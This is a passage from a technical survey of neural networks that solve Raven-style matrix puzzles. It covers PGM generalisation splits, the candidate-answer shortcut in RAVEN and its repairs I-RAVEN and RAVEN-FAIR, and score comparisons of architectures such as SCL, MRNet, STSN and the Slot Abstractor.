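On the two held-out-attribute splits, WReN's scores matched the blind network's to one decimal place. This may be a coincidence or a copying error in one of the two published tables, but it matters little because WReN scored close to chance on both splits.

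Unfamiliar rules can't explain WReN's sharp drop in accuracy on the extrapolation test puzzles, because these use the same rules as the interpolation puzzles. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may not properly encode shades and sizes outside its training range. If so, a better encoder might fix the problem, but a better reasoning module would not.

Barrett and colleagues warn in a footnote that absolute scores are not comparable across splits, because the test sets focus on different held-out material and so may differ in underlying difficulty. The test column is therefore not a reliable ranking of how hard each kind of novelty is.

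WReN scored higher on the interpolation split than on the neutral split, 64.4 against 62.6 percent, even though the interpolation test uses values it had never seen. This is probably because colour and size have only half as many values in each set, which makes the puzzles simpler. Its validation score on that split was also high, at 79.0 percent. WReN did worse on held-out attribute pairs than on held-out triple pairs, but it also did much worse on the familiar puzzles in the attribute-pairs split, 46.7 against 63.9 percent. Part of the difference therefore comes from the puzzles themselves rather than the held-out pairs.

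The gap between validation and test accuracy is a better guide to generalisation, but it can also reflect a difference in difficulty, because the test puzzles must contain the held-out element and the validation puzzles can't. In the line-type split, for example, every test puzzle has a rule on lines, which are easier than shapes. It is safest to compare different networks on the same test set.

Few researchers have compared networks across the PGM splits. Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected PGM results for 32 methods and found that only nine, variants of four networks, had scores on all eight splits. Another eight had a score on at least one split besides the neutral one. They attribute this to the dataset's size, since testing all eight splits means training on 1.2 million puzzles eight times. As a result, most published PGM scores come from the neutral split, where the test puzzles contain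 no new rules. One network in their collection solved 98.0 percent of neutral puzzles but 14.9 percent of extrapolation puzzles.

### Training the network to name the rules

Barrett and colleagues also tried to improve transfer without changing WReN's comparisons. They trained it both to choose the right candidate and to predict which rules the puzzle contained. Each puzzle's label has 12 yes-or-no entries: two for the object types, five for the attributes and five for the relations. A puzzle with a progression on shape colour has a yes for shape, colour and progression. If it has a second rule, that rule's entries are also marked yes.

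The network then minimises

total loss = answer loss + β × label loss

where β sets the weight of the labels. Barrett and colleagues used β = 10 for this training and β = 0 for the ordinary kind.

The labels list the objects, attributes and relations in a puzzle, but not which relation goes with which attribute. For example, a puzzle with a progression on shape size and XOR on line colour has the label "shape, line, colour, size, progression, XOR". A puzzle with XOR on shape size and a progression on line colour has the same label.

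| Split | Validation, no labels | Validation, with labels | Test, no labels | Test, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0 | 77.2 | 62.6 | 76.9 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 92.3 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9 | 74.5 | 41.9 | 56.3 |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7 | 73.4 | 27.2 | 51.7 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 80.0 | 19.0 | 20.1 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 93.6 | 17.2 | 15.5 |
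| Held-out line type | 59.5 | 78.1 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Held-out shape colour | 59.1 | 85.2 | 12.5 | 13.0 |

The labels raised accuracy on familiar puzzles in every split, by 11 to 27 points. They also helped when familiar rules appeared in new combinations, raising WReN's accuracy from 41.9 to 56.3 percent on triple pairs and from 27.2 to 51.7 percent on attribute pairs. But accuracy on held-out triples rose only from 19.0 to 20.1 percent, and on extrapolation it fell slightly.

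The result on held-out triples is the most informative because the training labels still included every relation and every attribute. The network was trained to predict "progression" and "line colour" separately, and it became much better at the 22 rules it trained on, but it could hardly use the two together when the combination was new.

Whether the labels count as inductive bias depends on how the term is defined. They change the training objective, and so which solution the network tends to learn, but they also add information about each training puzzle. If they count as extra data, the experiment shows that better data about familiar rules did little to help the network with unfamiliar ones.

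Barrett and colleagues also used the labels to examine WReN's errors. WReN chose the right answer in 87.4 percent of the puzzles whose rules it named correctly and in 34.8 percent of the others. The gap was widest for the relation: accuracy was 86.8 percent when WReN named the relation correctly and 32.1 percent when it did not, while for the object type the figures were 78.2 and 62.2 percent. Hard puzzles would produce errors on both tasks, so this correlation does not prove that naming the rule led the network to the answer.

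Other researchers got mixed results from the same idea. Zhang and colleagues tried it on RAVEN, where it made no difference to WReN and cut the accuracy of their best network from 59.6 to 20.7 percent. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that several later groups also saw performance drop on RAVEN and its variants, and that they overcame the problem by encoding the rules differently. On PGM, the original encoding raised the accuracy of the Scattering Compositional Learner from 40.8 to 79.6 percent on held-out attribute pairs but lowered it from 27.0 to 23.0 percent on held-out triples. With their encoding, accuracy on the triples rose slightly, from 27.0 to 30.8 percent.

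### The flaw in RAVEN's answer sets

Zhang and colleagues wanted RAVEN to be smaller and more varied than PGM because they feared that models could do well on a huge, uniform dataset by fitting it rather than by reasoning. RAVEN's puzzles are split equally among seven layouts, from a single centred shape to a large shape with a grid of small ones inside it. The rules apply only along rows and are of four types: constant, progression, arithmetic, and distribute three, in which each row contains the same three values. A puzzle has 6.29 rules on average.

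Zhang and colleagues made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right answer. They considered this a way to make the puzzles harder, because each puzzle has so many rules that a wrong answer breaking just one is hard to spot. The changes also made the right answer the one most similar to all the others.

The example puzzle from earlier, whose answer is a large square of shade 7, shows how this works. RAVEN's method might produce these candidates:

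| Candidate | Type | Size | Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | square | large | 6 |
| B | circle | large | 7 |
| C | square | medium | 7 |
| D | square | large | 5 |
| E | square | large | 7 |
| F | triangle | large | 7 |
| G | square | large | 8 |
| H | square | small | 7 |

Six of the eight candidates are squares, six are large and five have shade 7. A solver can pick candidate E, the large square of shade 7, by taking the most common value of each attribute, without seeing the grid.

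Zhang and colleagues had not run a context-blind test. Benny and colleagues did, and their network solved 80.17 percent of RAVEN puzzles from the candidates alone. The same type of network solved 72.5 percent when it also received the grid. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in the Contrastive Perceptual Inference Network (CoPINet), then one of the best RAVEN solvers. Its accuracy was 91.4 percent with the grid and 95.0 percent after they masked all eight given panels.

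A network that scores each candidate separately, as WReN does, cannot use this shortcut, because finding the most common values requires comparing the candidates. Benny and colleagues tested this by changing two networks that normally see all the candidates. They removed the part of CoPINet that contrasts the candidates, and its accuracy on RAVEN fell from 91.4 to 18.4 percent. The Logic Embedding Network (LEN) fell from 72.9 to 29.9 percent when its overall summary of the puzzle no longer included the candidates.

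Here an assumption in the architecture determined whether a network could learn the wrong solution. CoPINet compares the candidate answers, which is a sensible way to solve multiple-choice problems. Its contrast part helped on PGM, where removing it cut accuracy from 56.4 to 42.7 percent, but on RAVEN it also made the shortcut easy to find. Scoring each answer separately is more restrictive, and this prevented networks from learning the shortcut.

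### Two repairs: I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR

Sheng Hu and colleagues discovered the flaw at about the same time as Benny's group, and each group produced a corrected dataset. Both datasets keep RAVEN's puzzles and rules and change only the wrong answers.

Hu's version is I-RAVEN, short for Impartial-RAVEN, which Wu and colleagues call Balanced-RAVEN. According to Benny and colleagues, the generator chooses three attribute changes in advance and forms the wrong answers from all their combinations. Mondal and colleagues call the procedure an attribute bisection tree, because each change doubles the number of candidates. In the example, the changes could be circle for square, medium for large and shade 6 for shade 7. Starting from the right answer, the set grows to two candidates, then four, then eight.

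An I-RAVEN answer set can have four squares and four circles, four large shapes and four medium ones, and four shapes in each of two shades. Because the values of each attribute appear equally often, a network can't find the answer by picking the most common ones. In Małkiński and Mańdziuk's table, a ResNet that sees only the answer choices scores 12.2 percent on I-RAVEN, about the 12.5 percent expected from guessing.

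The candidates in I-RAVEN's symmetric answer sets differ in only three attributes, so a solver needs only the three rules that govern them, however many rules the puzzle contains. Working out one of these rules cuts the eight candidates to four, and working out a second cuts them to two. A solver that always found two of the three rules and then guessed would score 50 percent.

Benny and colleagues' version, RAVEN-FAIR, builds the answer set one candidate at a time, starting with the right answer. The program repeatedly picks any candidate already in the set, changes one attribute, and adds the result if it does not also solve the puzzle. Since a wrong answer may be made from another wrong answer, the right one is no longer always at the centre of the group. Their context-blind network scored 17.24 percent on RAVEN-FAIR.

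That is still a little above chance, and the procedure may explain why. The right answer is there from the start, so if the program picks each existing candidate with equal probability, the expected number of candidates made directly from it is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7, or about 2.6. The average candidate is linked by a single change to only 1.75 others (seven links, each shared by two candidates). A network that favours candidates with more links will therefore beat chance slightly.

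Benny and colleagues accept a blind score slightly above chance, because wrong answers must resemble the right one to make the puzzle challenging. When they instead drew the wrong answers at random from the same kind of image, the blind score was 13.1 percent, but an ordinary ResNet that scored candidates separately solved 82.9 percent of the puzzles, against 58.4 percent on RAVEN-FAIR. Presumably, one or two rules were enough to eliminate most of the candidates. Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend I-RAVEN because it has no measurable leak. By the same standard, PGM's neutral split is about as leaky as RAVEN-FAIR.

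Neither repair adds a held-out split. The test puzzles in both datasets use the same rules, attributes and layouts as the training puzzles, so a high score on I-RAVEN is comparable to a high score on PGM's neutral split and is little evidence that a network can apply a rule it was not trained on.

### Which older scores are in doubt

Małkiński and Mańdziuk list scores on RAVEN and I-RAVEN for several networks that researchers developed before the repair.

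| Network | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | 91.4 | 46.1 |
| LEN | 72.9 | 41.4 |
| ResNet-18 with tree module | 59.6 | 40.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 53.4 | 40.3 |
| WReN | 14.7 | 23.8 |

CoPINet scored 91.4 percent on RAVEN, above the 84.4 percent average of the college students whom Zhang and colleagues tested. On I-RAVEN its score fell by half, and it lost much of its lead over a plain image network.

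The two ResNet rows matter more for the question of whether built-in structure helps. Zhang and colleagues proposed the Dynamic Residual Tree, a module that arranges a network's computation to follow the puzzle's layout. Adding it to ResNet-18 raised accuracy on RAVEN from 53.4 to 59.6 percent, which they took as evidence that structural information helps. On I-RAVEN the two networks score about the same, at 40.4 and 40.3 percent. The earlier gain may have come from better use of the biased answer candidates, so it no longer supports the case for building in structure.

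Zhang and colleagues' transfer tests have the same weakness. They trained the network with the tree module on puzzles with one centred shape, where it scored 51.9 percent, and tested it on three layouts with two shapes, where it scored 35.5 to 40.0 percent. They read this as a sign of weak compositional reasoning. But the most common attribute values identify the right answer in every layout, so a network that had learned to count them would transfer too.

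The survey gives no I-RAVEN score for some networks from that period, such as MXGNet and Rel-AIR, which scored 83.9 and 94.1 percent on RAVEN. Both received all the candidates at once, but their scores could still be genuine, since a network with access to the shortcut does not necessarily use it. The Scattering Compositional Learner scored 91.6 percent on RAVEN but 12.2 percent when Wu and colleagues masked the grid, so it must have been relying on the puzzle.

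Wu and colleagues report the human average beside their I-RAVEN results, noting that the students had solved original RAVEN puzzles. In those puzzles, a person could notice that one candidate resembles all the others, but it is unknown whether any of the students did.

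## Comparisons of architectures across benchmarks

PGM's neutral split and I-RAVEN both test networks on familiar rules, but a network can solve nearly every puzzle in one and fewer than a third in the other. Such a gap suggests that the network's structure or training suits one dataset rather than matrix puzzles in general. This section compares four networks that reached high scores between 2020 and 2023: the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), the Multi-scale Relation Network (MRNet), the Multi-Layer Relation Network (MLRN) and the Slot Transformer Scoring Network (STSN). All four can score the eight candidate answers one at a time, as WReN does, but they differ in how they process the puzzle before scoring.

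### Networks built around attributes, rows and columns

Wu and colleagues designed SCL on the assumption that a relation means the same thing for every attribute. With a candidate in the empty place, the network works as follows:

1. A small convolutional network turns each of the nine panels into 80 numbers.
2. SCL splits these into ten groups of eight, applies the same attribute network to every group, and joins the outputs into 80 new numbers.
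3. For each of the 80 positions, it collects the number in that position from all nine panels, which gives 80 lists of nine numbers.
4. The same relation network processes every list and outputs five numbers for each.
5. A final network turns the resulting 400 numbers into a score.

Suppose that in the example puzzle one position holds the shade and another the size, with small, medium and large coded as 1, 2 and 3. With the right candidate in place, the lists are (1, 2, 3, 2, 2, 4, 4, 3, 7) for shade and (1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3) for size. The same relation network processes both lists, so it can use what it learns about constant rows from sizes for shades too. It receives the nine numbers in a fixed order and has to learn which of them belong together, because rows and columns are not built in.

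SCL is also tiny. Małkiński and Mańdziuk counted 137,286 trainable weights, against about 1.2 million for WReN.

SCL's training data does not specify that size and shade should be encoded in separate positions, so Wu and colleagues checked whether they were. They found one output that fell by about 2.5 with each step up in size. They also fitted a linear formula to predict the true attribute values from SCL's outputs, and it was right 99.4 percent of the time for puzzles with a single centred shape, but 79.8 percent of the time for panels with a 3 by 3 grid of shapes. SCL therefore did learn to separate attributes, as its design intends, though less cleanly in crowded panels.

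MRNet, by Benny and colleagues, builds in the layout of the puzzle. An encoder represents each panel at three resolutions: a 20 by 20 map, a 5 by 5 map and a single vector. At each resolution, the network joins the three panels of a row and passes them through a relation network, then does the same for every other row and column with the same weights. This gives three row outputs and three column outputs. The network then compares the three rows with a distance, calculated separately for each feature:

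d = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)²

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the values of that feature in the three rows. Suppose the relation network has learned to output the third shade minus the sum of the first two. With the right answer, the rows give 0, 0 and 0, so d = 0. With the wrong candidate of shade 6, they give 0, 0 and −1, so d = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The model does the same for columns, adds the two results, and passes the information from all three resolutions to a final scoring network.

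MRNet's design assumes that rules concern three panels in a line, that the same rule repeats in every line, that the order of the lines does not matter, and that rows and columns work alike. These assumptions come directly from the format of matrix puzzles. Unlike SCL, MRNet does not require a relation to work the same way for every attribute.

### Networks with fewer assumptions about the format

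MLRN extends WReN. WReN adds up its comparisons of all pairs of panels at once, so it has only one chance to compare. Jahrens and Martinetz (2020), in *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks*, kept a separate sum for each panel i:

hᵢ′ = Σ g(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over all panels j

Each new vector hᵢ′ describes panel i and its relations to the others, and the next layer compares these vectors in pairs. Two layers therefore let the network relate three panels, as the addition and XOR rules require. Going from one layer to three, with everything else unchanged, raised accuracy on XOR puzzles from 69.2 to 78.1 percent and hardly changed accuracy on the other relations. MLRN is not built around rows, columns or attributes, though it tags each panel with its position in the grid.

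Jahrens and Martinetz also changed the input. Accuracy was lower on colour puzzles than on the others, and they suspected that the network was losing differences in shade before it compared the panels. They therefore replaced each pixel's brightness with 20 numbers, each of which is largest at a particular brightness level. In the three-layer network, this raised accuracy on colour puzzles from 71.8 to 93.8 percent. The encoding could be used for any greyscale image, but they chose it to fix a weakness they had seen on PGM.

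Much of the improvement over WReN came from neither change.

| Network and training | PGM neutral accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| WReN, as Barrett and colleagues trained it | 62.6 |
| One layer, with a penalty on large weights in place of dropout | 82.3 |
| One layer, with the penalty and a different optimiser (LAMB) | 94.1 |
| Three layers, with the penalty and the brightness encoding | 96.4 |
| Three layers, with the penalty, the brightness encoding and LAMB | 98.0 |

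Replacing the optimiser and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised the score of a network essentially the same as WReN by 31.5 points. WReN's lead over ResNet-50 had been 20.6 points. A table of scores from different papers therefore compares training methods as well as architectures, and differences of 10 or 20 points between networks trained by different groups are weak evidence about architecture alone.

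Results could also vary between training runs. Jahrens and Martinetz trained the same network several times with the same settings, and about half of the runs got stuck at a lower accuracy, where the brightness encoding brought no benefit.

STSN is the model that Mondal and colleagues designed to do without task-specific parts. Its object encoder, slot attention, starts with a fixed number of empty vectors, called slots, which it fills with random values. The slots compete for the regions of the image, each slot updates itself with a weighted average of the regions it has won, and the process runs three times. To push each slot towards a single object, the model also has to redraw every panel from its slots, drawing one slot at a time and combining the results. The training loss is

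total loss = 1000 × redrawing error + answer loss

The model rescales each slot feature relative to its values elsewhere in the same puzzle, so that a shade counts as dark or light compared with the other objects. It also adds a tag for each panel's row and column. A transformer then receives the slots of all nine panels, 144 vectors for PGM, and produces the candidate's score.

STSN has no part that compares rows, no shared relation network and no separate channels for attributes. But Mondal and colleagues did fit one setting to each dataset, the number of slots, which they set to the largest number of objects a panel can contain (16 for PGM and nine for I-RAVEN). Someone who did not know the dataset would have to guess that number.

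### Scores on three benchmarks

Mondal and colleagues compared these networks on PGM, I-RAVEN and a new benchmark, CLEVR-Matrices, which they built with the software used to render the CLEVR dataset's 3D scenes. Its panels contain cubes, spheres and cylinders in three sizes and eight colours, on a grid rotated to a random angle in each puzzle. The lighting varies between panels, and each object is randomly metal or rubber. Shape, colour and size follow simple rules or none. A further rule governs the objects' locations in two of the three types of puzzle, and their number in the third. Its answer sets follow the same procedure as I-RAVEN's. The benchmark has 48,000 training puzzles and no held-out split.

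The table gives the test accuracies that Mondal and colleagues report, in percent. A dash means that they list no score.

| Network | PGM neutral | I-RAVEN | CLEVR-Matrices | PGM interpolation | PGM extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STSN | 98.2 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 20.4 |
| MLRN | 98.0 | 29.8 | 30.8 | 57.8 | 14.9 |
| MRNet | 93.4 | – | – | 68.1 | 19.2 |
| SCL | 88.9 | 95.0 | 70.5 | – | – |
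| Rel-Base | 85.5 | – | – | – | 22.1 |
| WReN | 62.6 | 23.8 | – | 64.4 | 17.2 |
| Wild-ResNet | 48.0 | 44.3 | – | – | – |
| ResNet | 42.0 | 40.3 | – | – | – |

Only STSN did well on all three benchmarks. Mondal and colleagues concluded from this that splitting scenes into objects may be central to solving such puzzles, and that a network that splits scenes this way does not need assumptions specific to one puzzle format.

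MLRN's collapse on I-RAVEN may not support that conclusion. Mondal and colleagues suggest that some aspect of its architecture may be overfit to PGM, but MLRN assumes less about the puzzle format than SCL, which did well on I-RAVEN. The collapse may instead be due to the size of the training set. PGM has 1.2 million training puzzles, I-RAVEN 42,000 and CLEVR-Matrices 48,000, and a network with few built-in assumptions needs more examples. Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe a similar case, a version of WReN with attention added, which did worse than simple baselines on RAVEN but improved substantially when its developers made the training set five times larger.

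The plain networks at the bottom of the table have the least structure and score below 50 percent on both benchmarks, so removing assumptions is not enough for a model to perform well.

However, structure that doesn't suit the task can be worse than none. Benny and colleagues trained several networks on RAVEN-FAIR so that each had to score the candidates separately. A plain ResNet solved 58.3 percent of the puzzles, more than three networks with dedicated relational parts: LEN (50.9 percent), CoPINet (36.5 percent) and WReN (30.3 percent). MRNet, which also has such parts, solved 86.8 percent.

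### What the object encoder replaced

On I-RAVEN, the object encoder gave STSN, a general-purpose network, almost no advantage over SCL, a task-specific network with 137,000 weights. When Mondal and colleagues retrained SCL with the image augmentations, dropout and rescaling used for STSN, its accuracy rose to 95.5 percent, against 95.7 for STSN. Each figure is the best of five runs, and chance variation in a test set of 14,000 puzzles could produce a gap of that size.

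"Learning to Reason over Visual Objects", which introduced STSN, also tested a hybrid that feeds slots from slot attention into SCL's relation network. The hybrid scored 90.4 percent, lower than SCL, which suggests that object slots are not a better input for every architecture. A likely reason is that slots come in no fixed order, while SCL's relation network needs each position to mean the same thing in all nine panels so that, for example, it compares shade with shade. A transformer can handle objects in any order, so STSN's success may owe as much to the match between its object encoder and its transformer as to either part.

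On PGM's neutral split, MLRN came within 0.2 points of STSN while representing whole panels as vectors, so the result does not show that object representations are necessary. They do matter within STSN, since removing slot attention lowered its accuracy on I-RAVEN by more than 20 points, but other networks matched the full model's accuracy by other means.

The best evidence for the object encoder comes from CLEVR-Matrices, where SCL trailed STSN by 29 points, too large a gap to attribute to differences between runs. Mondal and colleagues argue that SCL and MLRN could not handle the more complex images because they lack a precise object encoder. SCL had learned to read attributes well from flat grey shapes, but shadows, textures and rotated grids make that much harder.

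This supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. An object encoder helps a network represent the contents of complicated panels, but the comparison doesn't show whether such a network also needs built-in assumptions about the rules. Testing this would require adding SCL's relational assumptions, in a form that works with slots in any order, to a network with an object encoder and evaluating it on CLEVR-Matrices. Mondal and colleagues tested their hybrid only on I-RAVEN.

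SCL's central assumption lowers its accuracy on one type of puzzle from an earlier dataset. In these puzzles, a rule applies to one attribute in one row and to another attribute in the next, such as a progression of colours followed by a progression of sizes. SCL's relation network receives one feature at a time, so it cannot directly compare the colour progression with the size progression. STSN averaged 88 percent on these puzzles and SCL averaged 83.5 percent. The gap is small given that SCL's main assumption is false here, perhaps because its final scoring network receives all the relation outputs together and can partly compensate.

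The extrapolation column is weak evidence for any architecture. Rel-Base, a simple network that Spratley, Ehinger and Miller developed in 2020, scored 22.1 percent, slightly above STSN's 20.4 percent. As Małkiński and Mańdziuk describe it, Rel-Base encodes each panel with a shallow ResNet and combines the nine vectors with a one-dimensional convolution. It has no object encoder and no component for rows or attributes. STSN scored lower even though Mondal and colleagues had trained its encoder to reconstruct images from both the neutral and extrapolation splits. The encoder, though not the transformer, had therefore already seen the dark shades and large sizes that the extrapolation split keeps out of training.

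This is weak evidence for the simpler network, because both scores are within 10 points of the 12.5 percent expected from guessing, and Mondal and colleagues trained STSN only once on each of the three PGM splits they used. A second run might have reversed the order. They did not run STSN on the other five splits because of PGM's size, so there is no score for how well it applies a held-out rule triple.

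### A design that suited RAVEN better than PGM

Wei and Chen built their first network, RS-CNN, around two facts about matrix puzzles: swapping two rows does not change the rules along the rows, and turning rows into columns does not change the answer. The network uses an encoder like MRNet's. It extracts one "rule vector" from rows 1 and 2 and another from rows 2 and 3 with a candidate in place, then selects the candidate that makes the two vectors most alike. To make the order of rows irrelevant, the network computes the vectors for both orders and is trained to make them all similar.

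RS-CNN solved 99.3 percent of the puzzles on I-RAVEN and 82.8 percent on PGM. RAVEN's rules always run along the rows, but a PGM rule can run along the rows or down the columns, so for PGM the network joins a row vector to a column vector. This treats every puzzle as if it had rules in both directions, but most PGM puzzles have only one rule. If that rule is a progression of line colours down the columns, the rows have nothing in common for the row vector to capture, and half of the joined vector is noise.

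Wei and Chen tried to fix this by adding a network to predict which attributes were varying at random, but it didn't help. A small network that processed the joined vector helped only in part.

The RS-CNN paper describes the model's inductive bias as incompatible with PGM, but its own tests complicate that account. Removing the two invariances lowered accuracy from 82.8 to 76.1 percent on PGM, and from 97.9 to 74.7 percent on the I-RAVEN layout with a 3 by 3 grid of shapes. The invariances therefore helped on both datasets, though much less on PGM. The conflict with PGM probably came from the accompanying assumption that rows and columns both carry a rule.

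The second network, RS-TRAN, replaces the convolutional parts of the first with transformers. It cuts each panel into 16 patches, and the first transformer produces one vector per patch. For each patch position, the network joins the vectors of the three panels in every row, and for PGM in every column too. A second transformer compares these rows and columns, and the network averages the resulting scores. Because the average doesn't depend on order, swapping rows changes little, without a separate mechanism for this. The network doesn't have to find a rule in both rows and columns.

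RS-TRAN, a transformer, scored 98.7 percent on I-RAVEN and 97.5 percent on PGM. It is more flexible than RS-CNN but still groups panels into rows and columns. Małkiński and Mańdziuk list a vision transformer that also works on patches but lacks this grouping, and it scored 72.7 percent on PGM's neutral split. The two networks also differ in training and other details, so the grouping cannot explain the whole 25-point gap. Still, the comparison suggests that Wei and Chen kept a useful part of the assumption when they removed the false part.

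The I-RAVEN scores of RS-CNN and RS-TRAN are not comparable with those of SCL or STSN, as their paper acknowledges, because RS-CNN was trained on 80,000 puzzles per layout and RS-TRAN on 155,000, while the standard dataset has 6,000. On PGM, both were trained on the same set as the other models.

### New values, new combinations and new rules

The high scores so far are on puzzles whose rules, combinations and values all occurred in training. PGM's other splits measure how well networks generalise beyond such puzzles. The table gives test accuracies in percent for networks trained without rule labels. The SCL row comes from later training runs by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, whose score on the neutral split is slightly below the original result. The last row is for the Slot Abstractor, a successor to STSN.

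| Network | Neutral | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Triple pairs | Attribute pairs | Triples | Shape colour | Line type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WReN | 62.6 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 41.9 | 27.2 | 19.0 | 12.5 | 14.4 |
| Vision transformer | 72.7 | 67.7 | 16.4 | 44.1 | 34.1 | 15.9 | – | – |
| RS-TRAN | 97.5 | 77.2 | 19.2 | 43.6 | 28.4 | 22.2 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| SCL | 85.6 | 55.8 | 17.3 | 64.5 | 40.8 | 27.0 | 12.7 | 15.1 |
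| MRNet | 93.4 | 68.1 | 19.2 | 55.3 | 38.4 | 25.9 | 16.9 | 30.1 |
| Slot Abstractor | 91.5 | 91.6 | 39.3 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 16.7 |

RS-TRAN's accuracy was 35 percentage points higher than WReN's on the neutral puzzles, but less than 2 points higher on new pairs of familiar triples and about 1 point higher on new pairs of attributes. It learned the training distribution far better than WReN but did not learn to combine familiar elements in new ways. Wei and Chen consider these results a failure because the puzzles are so regular.

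MRNet and SCL, whose relational assumptions are stricter, did better than RS-TRAN on both kinds of pair and on held-out triples. The vision transformer, which has the least relational structure of the networks in the table, did worst on held-out triples, at 15.9 percent. These figures come from several groups with different training methods, and most are single runs, but they do not support the idea that networks with looser relational assumptions transfer relations better.

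Benny and colleagues made a more controlled comparison with MRNet. Two changes to the training loss raised its neutral accuracy from 75.2 to 93.4 percent. One gave the right candidate as much weight as the seven wrong ones together, and the other applied the loss to each resolution's own prediction as well as to the joint one. Accuracy on held-out triples rose only from 25.3 to 25.9 percent, and the other held-out splits gained at most about 3 points. They concluded that MRNet's advantage on unfamiliar rules comes mainly from its architecture. That advantage is modest, and they describe the scores for extrapolation and shape colour as only slightly better than random.

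The image encoder also affects generalisation. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report results for a version of WReN with the same relational part but a different encoder, trained separately to reconstruct panels while representing factors such as size and shade in separate variables. Its neutral accuracy was 64.2 percent, little better than WReN's, but it reached 24.6 percent on held-out triples, against WReN's 19.0, and 36.8 percent on attribute pairs, against 27.2. Separating factors is useful for many kinds of images, and it improved accuracy on held-out triples almost as much as MRNet's use of rows and columns did.

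SCL looks far better on a test that Wu and colleagues devised themselves. They took nine pairs of a relation and an attribute, such as progression on colour. For each pair, they made a dataset in which every test puzzle contained the pair and no training puzzle did. SCL averaged 90.0 percent on the test puzzles, about 2 points below its accuracy on familiar ones, while CoPINet averaged 34.7 percent, 14.6 points below its own.

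SCL scored 27.0 percent on PGM's held-out triples, which also combine familiar relations and attributes in new ways. Part of the difference from I-RAVEN comes from the number of rules in each puzzle. In I-RAVEN's single-shape layout, a network that knew every rule except the held-out one would still answer correctly half the time. Most PGM puzzles have only one rule, so a network that cannot apply it has no other rule to narrow down the answers.

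That does not fully explain the result, because SCL scored well above 50 percent. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on the layout with two shapes side by side, it averaged 97.8 percent over the nine held-out pairs of relation and attribute. Its lowest score was 83.3 percent, on the pair in which the same three shape types recur in every row. The test was also easier than PGM's because it held out one pair at a time, so the relation network still trained on each relation with other attributes and each attribute with other relations. PGM removes seven of its 29 triples together. PGM's relations also include XOR, OR and AND, which act on sets of values rather than a single number per panel, and its panels contain lines and shapes that overlap. SCL's shared relation network seems to transfer a relation when the encoder produces clean attribute values, as it did on RAVEN's simpler layouts,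 and to lose most of that ability otherwise.

### Tightening the reasoning stage

The Slot Abstractor allows a comparison in which the object encoder stays much the same and the reasoning stage changes. Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*, replaced STSN's transformer with a stage that has a relational bottleneck, so that it passes on how objects compare but not what they look like. They split each slot into two vectors, z for the object's appearance and m for its position in the panel. The relation vectors s start out as the positions m, and each layer updates them:

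s′ = softmax( (zW₁)(zW₂)ᵀ / √D ) sW₃

The W matrices are learned weights, and D is the length of the vectors. Appearance z occurs only inside the softmax, where comparisons between objects determine how much each attends to the others. The layer's output is computed from s, whereas ordinary attention would also pass on the objects' appearance. The resulting model has no more task-specific parts than STSN but is more restricted in what it can learn, which shows that the two meanings of "weaker" are distinct.

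The more constrained network did worse than STSN on familiar puzzles but better on most unfamiliar ones. It scored 91.5 percent on the neutral split, against 98.2 for STSN, and 39.3 percent on extrapolation, against 20.4. With a fifth of the neutral training data, it solved 71.3 percent of the puzzles, while STSN solved 53.4 percent. These results fit the theory that a suitable restriction lets a network learn from fewer examples but makes it less flexible.

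The extrapolation gap is the most informative of these because both models' encoders had been trained on neutral images with the full range of shades and sizes. But that training may explain part of the Slot Abstractor's lead over networks such as MRNet, which did not have it. It also weakens the comparison on interpolation, where the Slot Abstractor scored 91.6 percent and STSN 78.5 percent, because STSN was trained on that split from scratch. Each PGM figure comes from a single training run.

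The same researchers ran a more controlled experiment on simpler puzzles. They trained networks on rules illustrated with five symbols and tested them on 95 others. All the networks used the same pretrained object encoder and differed only in the reasoning stage. The figures are average accuracies, in percent, over ten training runs.

| Reasoning stage | Same or different | Match the relation between two pairs | Complete a set of three | Copy a row's pattern |
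|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoRelNet | 50.5 | 49.8 | 26.8 | 43.5 |
| Transformer | 68.5 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 78.3 |
| Slot Abstractor | 96.4 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 96.4 |

The stage that withholds objects' appearance outperformed the one that passes it on in all four tasks, by 18 to 35 points. Withholding appearance is not enough by itself, since CoRelNet, which receives only a table of similarities, did worst of the three. CoRelNet succeeded on row patterns in the experiments of Kerg and colleagues, but there each object had a fixed place in the input. Here the slots come in random order, so a given cell of the table can compare different objects in every puzzle. The Slot Abstractor probably does better because it keeps objects' positions attached to their relations.

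On held-out triples, the Slot Abstractor scored 20.4 percent, about the same as WReN and below SCL and MRNet. The highest score in Mondal, Cohen and Webb's comparison was 32.1 percent, from ARII, a 2022 network. A relational bottleneck stops a network from tying a rule to particular symbols or shades, which helps when those are new. It does not make the network share a relation across attributes, because separate attention heads can still learn a different procedure for each attribute.

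## Ablations that remove or loosen one assumption at a time

Comparisons between different groups' networks rarely isolate one assumption, so some researchers run ablations, changing one part of a network and leaving the rest alone. Several groups have done this with the relational bottleneck, the restriction that lets only relations between objects reach the reasoning stage. They tested most of the altered networks on shapes that did not appear in training.

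### The Emergent Symbol Binding Network

CoRelNet, the network that passes on only a table of similarities, is a stripped-down version of the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, designed ESBN to learn rules without tying them to particular objects. It processes the images of a puzzle one at a time:

1. An encoder turns the image into a vector z.
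2. ESBN compares z with the stored vector of every earlier image by a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results.
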